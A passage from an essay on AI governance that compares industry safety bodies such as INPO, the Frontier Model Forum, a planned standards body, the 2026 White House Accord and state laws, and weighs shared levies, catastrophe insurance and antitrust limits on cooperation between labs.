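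A government regulator that can close plants backs up INPO. Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how this worked at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board for changes, and the company's top executives left.

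INPO had inspectors, consequences and a regulator, while Responsible Care at first had none of these. INPO's members also had a strong common interest, because another serious accident anywhere could have closed every plant in the country. INPO's success is hard to measure, though. American plants became much safer, but every operator had joined, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and the regulator was tightening its own rules at the same time.

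There are few frontier labs, just as there were few nuclear operators. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation, so the labs also share an interest in preventing one. But most electricity companies in the 1980s had local monopolies and lost nothing by teaching one another how to run a reactor. AI labs, like chemical companies, compete for the same customers, so a lab that teaches a rival may lose customers to it.

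### What the arrangements of 2026 assign

The Frontier Model Forum is the oldest of the labs' joint bodies. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum runs the agreement to share information about threats, and its AI Safety Fund pays for independent research. The fund is the labs' only current joint arrangement whose purpose is to support research by others, but it is small. The Forum announced it in 2023 with a little over $10 million, some of it from charities. Forum membership does not oblige a company to do a set amount of research.

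Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a stronger body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. In July 2026 he called for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The new body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves.

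The labs first wanted federal oversight, but the White House's draft order for such a body stalled. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in September that the labs would go ahead without federal oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. This removes an important part of the FINRA model. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has yet set out what enforcement powers the new body would have.

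Its planned tasks appear in 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the original report:

- supporting tests by third parties before a model's release
- setting rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- working out how labs should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- accrediting independent auditors

All of these concern safety practice. The organisers had not decided whether the body would also run tests, or how it would divide that work with the US government's testing centre.

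The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Its text, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes at length, says that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company is to set up four layers of control:

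1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, and ensure that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

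These are individual duties, and the Accord is fairly precise about who inside a company must perform them. Musk had said that safety was everyone's job at xAI, but the document he signed assigns part of it to a particular team and another part to a board committee. That should reduce diffusion of responsibility within a lab.

The Accord does very little to divide duties between labs. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update standards and best practices, but not to divide up research or pay for it together. But the first layer depends on research, because no lab can properly monitor a very capable model if nobody knows how to tell whether it is aligned. The Accord doesn't assign that research to anyone.

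The Accord is also voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump called it morally binding. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Its outside evaluators are an improvement on the early years of Responsible Care, but they report to the company's own board, and the Accord sets no penalty for ignoring them.

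State laws have penalties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California carries out the law to matter well beyond the state.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has passed a similar law. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting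 in 2028.

| Arrangement | What it asks of companies | Is safety research one of the main duties? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Voluntary sharing of information and support for a research fund | No, but the fund pays outsiders to do some |
| Planned standards body | Standards for tests, incident reports and audits | No |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, outside assessment and board oversight | No |
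| California | Published frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection | No |
| New York | Published frameworks and incident reports | No |
| Illinois | Similar duties, plus annual audits from 2028 | No |

California's law comes closest to assigning safety research, though neither of its two relevant provisions requires a lab to do any. One provides for a public computing cluster that researchers could use, but only if the state funds it. The other requires a state agency to publish anonymised summaries of the incidents that companies report, which could reveal patterns that no single lab would notice.

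A lab could bind itself under the same law, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. A company that wrote a research commitment into its framework might face a penalty for breaking it. That risk discourages companies from making such commitments. A $1 million fine would also be too small to matter much to a lab deciding whether to drop a $100 million research programme.

Lawmakers have good reasons to begin with companies' practices. An official can check whether a company has published a framework or hired an auditor, but can't easily check whether its research was any good. Still, these arrangements could all work as intended while an important research problem went unstudied, because none of them assigns research problems to particular labs the way a rescue service assigns ships to rescues.

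### Paying for research together

Labs could owe money instead of research, so that they would not have to judge one another's work. Each lab would pay a levy into a common fund, which would pay whoever could best do the research, including universities and non-profits. The ice patrol and Sematech both raised money from their members this way.

For AI, the charge could be based on a lab's spending on compute, so that labs adding more to the danger would generally pay more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A 1 percent levy on that spending would raise almost $100 million, nearly ten times what the Forum's fund started with.

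A common fund could also start with problems nobody else is studying. It would have to avoid backing a single approach, and its researchers would need access to the labs' private models, which funding alone would not secure. Labs might also cut their own safety research by the amount they paid into the fund, which would leave total spending unchanged but make more of the results public.

Hassabis has proposed something similar for testing models. He wrote that his standards body would need substantial funding, likely "mostly" from industry, to attract talented staff and pay for compute. That money would not fund research on making models safer, but a body that could collect it could collect a little more for such research.

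Insurance is another way to get the same result. Trout proposes that governments require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single mutual, an insurer that its customers own. An insurer that covered every lab would gain from research that no single lab would pay for. If a method cost 100 and cut each of five labs' expected accident losses by 60, it would save the insurer 300, so the insurer would have good reason to fund it and give it to every lab.

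Insurers in other industries have funded safety research, inspected their customers and charged careless ones more. Similar inspections and pricing would give AI labs a reason to improve their safety practice. But insurance can also make people less careful, since somebody else pays for their mistakes. Critics of using insurance this way point to insurers that set prices too low to win business, or helped customers tick boxes and hide information.

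Trout accepts that a badly designed insurance requirement could do more harm than good. Trout's proposal would cover only catastrophic risks and would forbid a lab to use an insurer that it alone owns, because the lab would still bear the risk. Trout has an interest in the subject as an employee of a company that insures AI, although the company did not fund the paper.

The main difficulty is that an insurer loses no more than its policies pay out. When deciding how much research to fund, it would ignore most of the harm from a very large disaster, just as a lab does if it cares only about its own losses. It would have no financial reason to guard against a catastrophe that left nobody to make a claim. A mutual is therefore a promising way to fund research on large but survivable accidents, while a levy suits the worst dangers better because it does not depend on expected claims.

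### Antitrust law

Rivals that agree to work together may break competition law. Felstead examines the worries that labs cooperating on safety might limit output, fix prices, divide up markets, or exchange commercially sensitive information. A joint promise to delay new models is the clearest example of limiting output. An agreement about who studies which safety problem looks a little like dividing a market, but it gives no lab a protected set of customers.

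Felstead argues that the fear of an antitrust case can stop labs from cooperating even if they would win it. Anthropic told a US government agency in 2024 that regulators should publish guidance on which safety coordination the law allows. The two federal antitrust agencies issued guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in 2024 without replacing them. Felstead wants Congress or the regulators to spell out which safety work is allowed.

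OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that OpenAI did not need an antitrust waiver to work on safety with Anthropic and Google, Claims Journal reported. He compared this cooperation to that in the airline industry, where competitors have long helped one another with safety.

Lehane is probably right about most research. US law is already fairly lenient toward joint research. Courts have to weigh its benefits against any harm to competition, and partners that register their project with the government face lower damages if they lose an antitrust suit. Three labs that jointly developed and published a test for deceptive behaviour would be hard to portray as conspiring against their customers.

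Felstead's worry is more serious for agreements that slow development or require labs to reveal unreleased work. A lab's own lawyers can also keep it out of a joint project if they are nervous, whatever OpenAI's lawyers think. Since labs can use legal risk as an excuse for doing nothing, clear guidance would be useful even if the risk is small, because it would show which labs the law had really held back.

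Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. According to a person familiar with the matter, it had become part of the annual defence bill by mid-September, but Claims Journal called the odds of any AI proposal passing by the end of the year slim. The exemption would make it safer for one lab to warn another about a danger, but as described, it does not mention agreements to divide or fund the research needed to address that danger.

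### Whether industry bodies protect incumbents

Companies that write the rules for their own industry can write them to keep others out. In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who writes them and whose interests they serve.

The planned standards body gives him some grounds for it. Three of the largest labs are designing it and would have a say in which models count as frontier and which auditors are acceptable. According to 李, some people in the industry fear that developers of open models will find it hard to take part in setting the standards. A $5 million audit is a minor expense for Google but could ruin a start-up.

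The labs can reply that the rules are meant for the most capable models, so a small company would not have to follow them until it built one. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to face evaluation at first, but could later if their models became capable enough. It would also be strange to exempt a dangerous model because its developer was new, since the people it might harm are owed the same care whoever built it.

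This is a good answer to the claim that small companies should face no rules, but it does not answer Gomez's question about who should write the rules. The original plan for federal oversight would have answered him better. It stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and both later signed the Accord, under which the companies police themselves. Without a government supervisor, the body could at least give votes to smaller developers and independent researchers, publish its reasons, and let companies appeal.

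The objection is much weaker against joint research than against joint certification. A body that certifies models can keep a competitor off the market, whereas a fund that publishes its results gives the competitor research it could not have afforded. If the levy rose with a lab's compute, the largest labs would pay most of it. They could still steer the fund towards methods that suited their models, so they should not control which projects it chooses.
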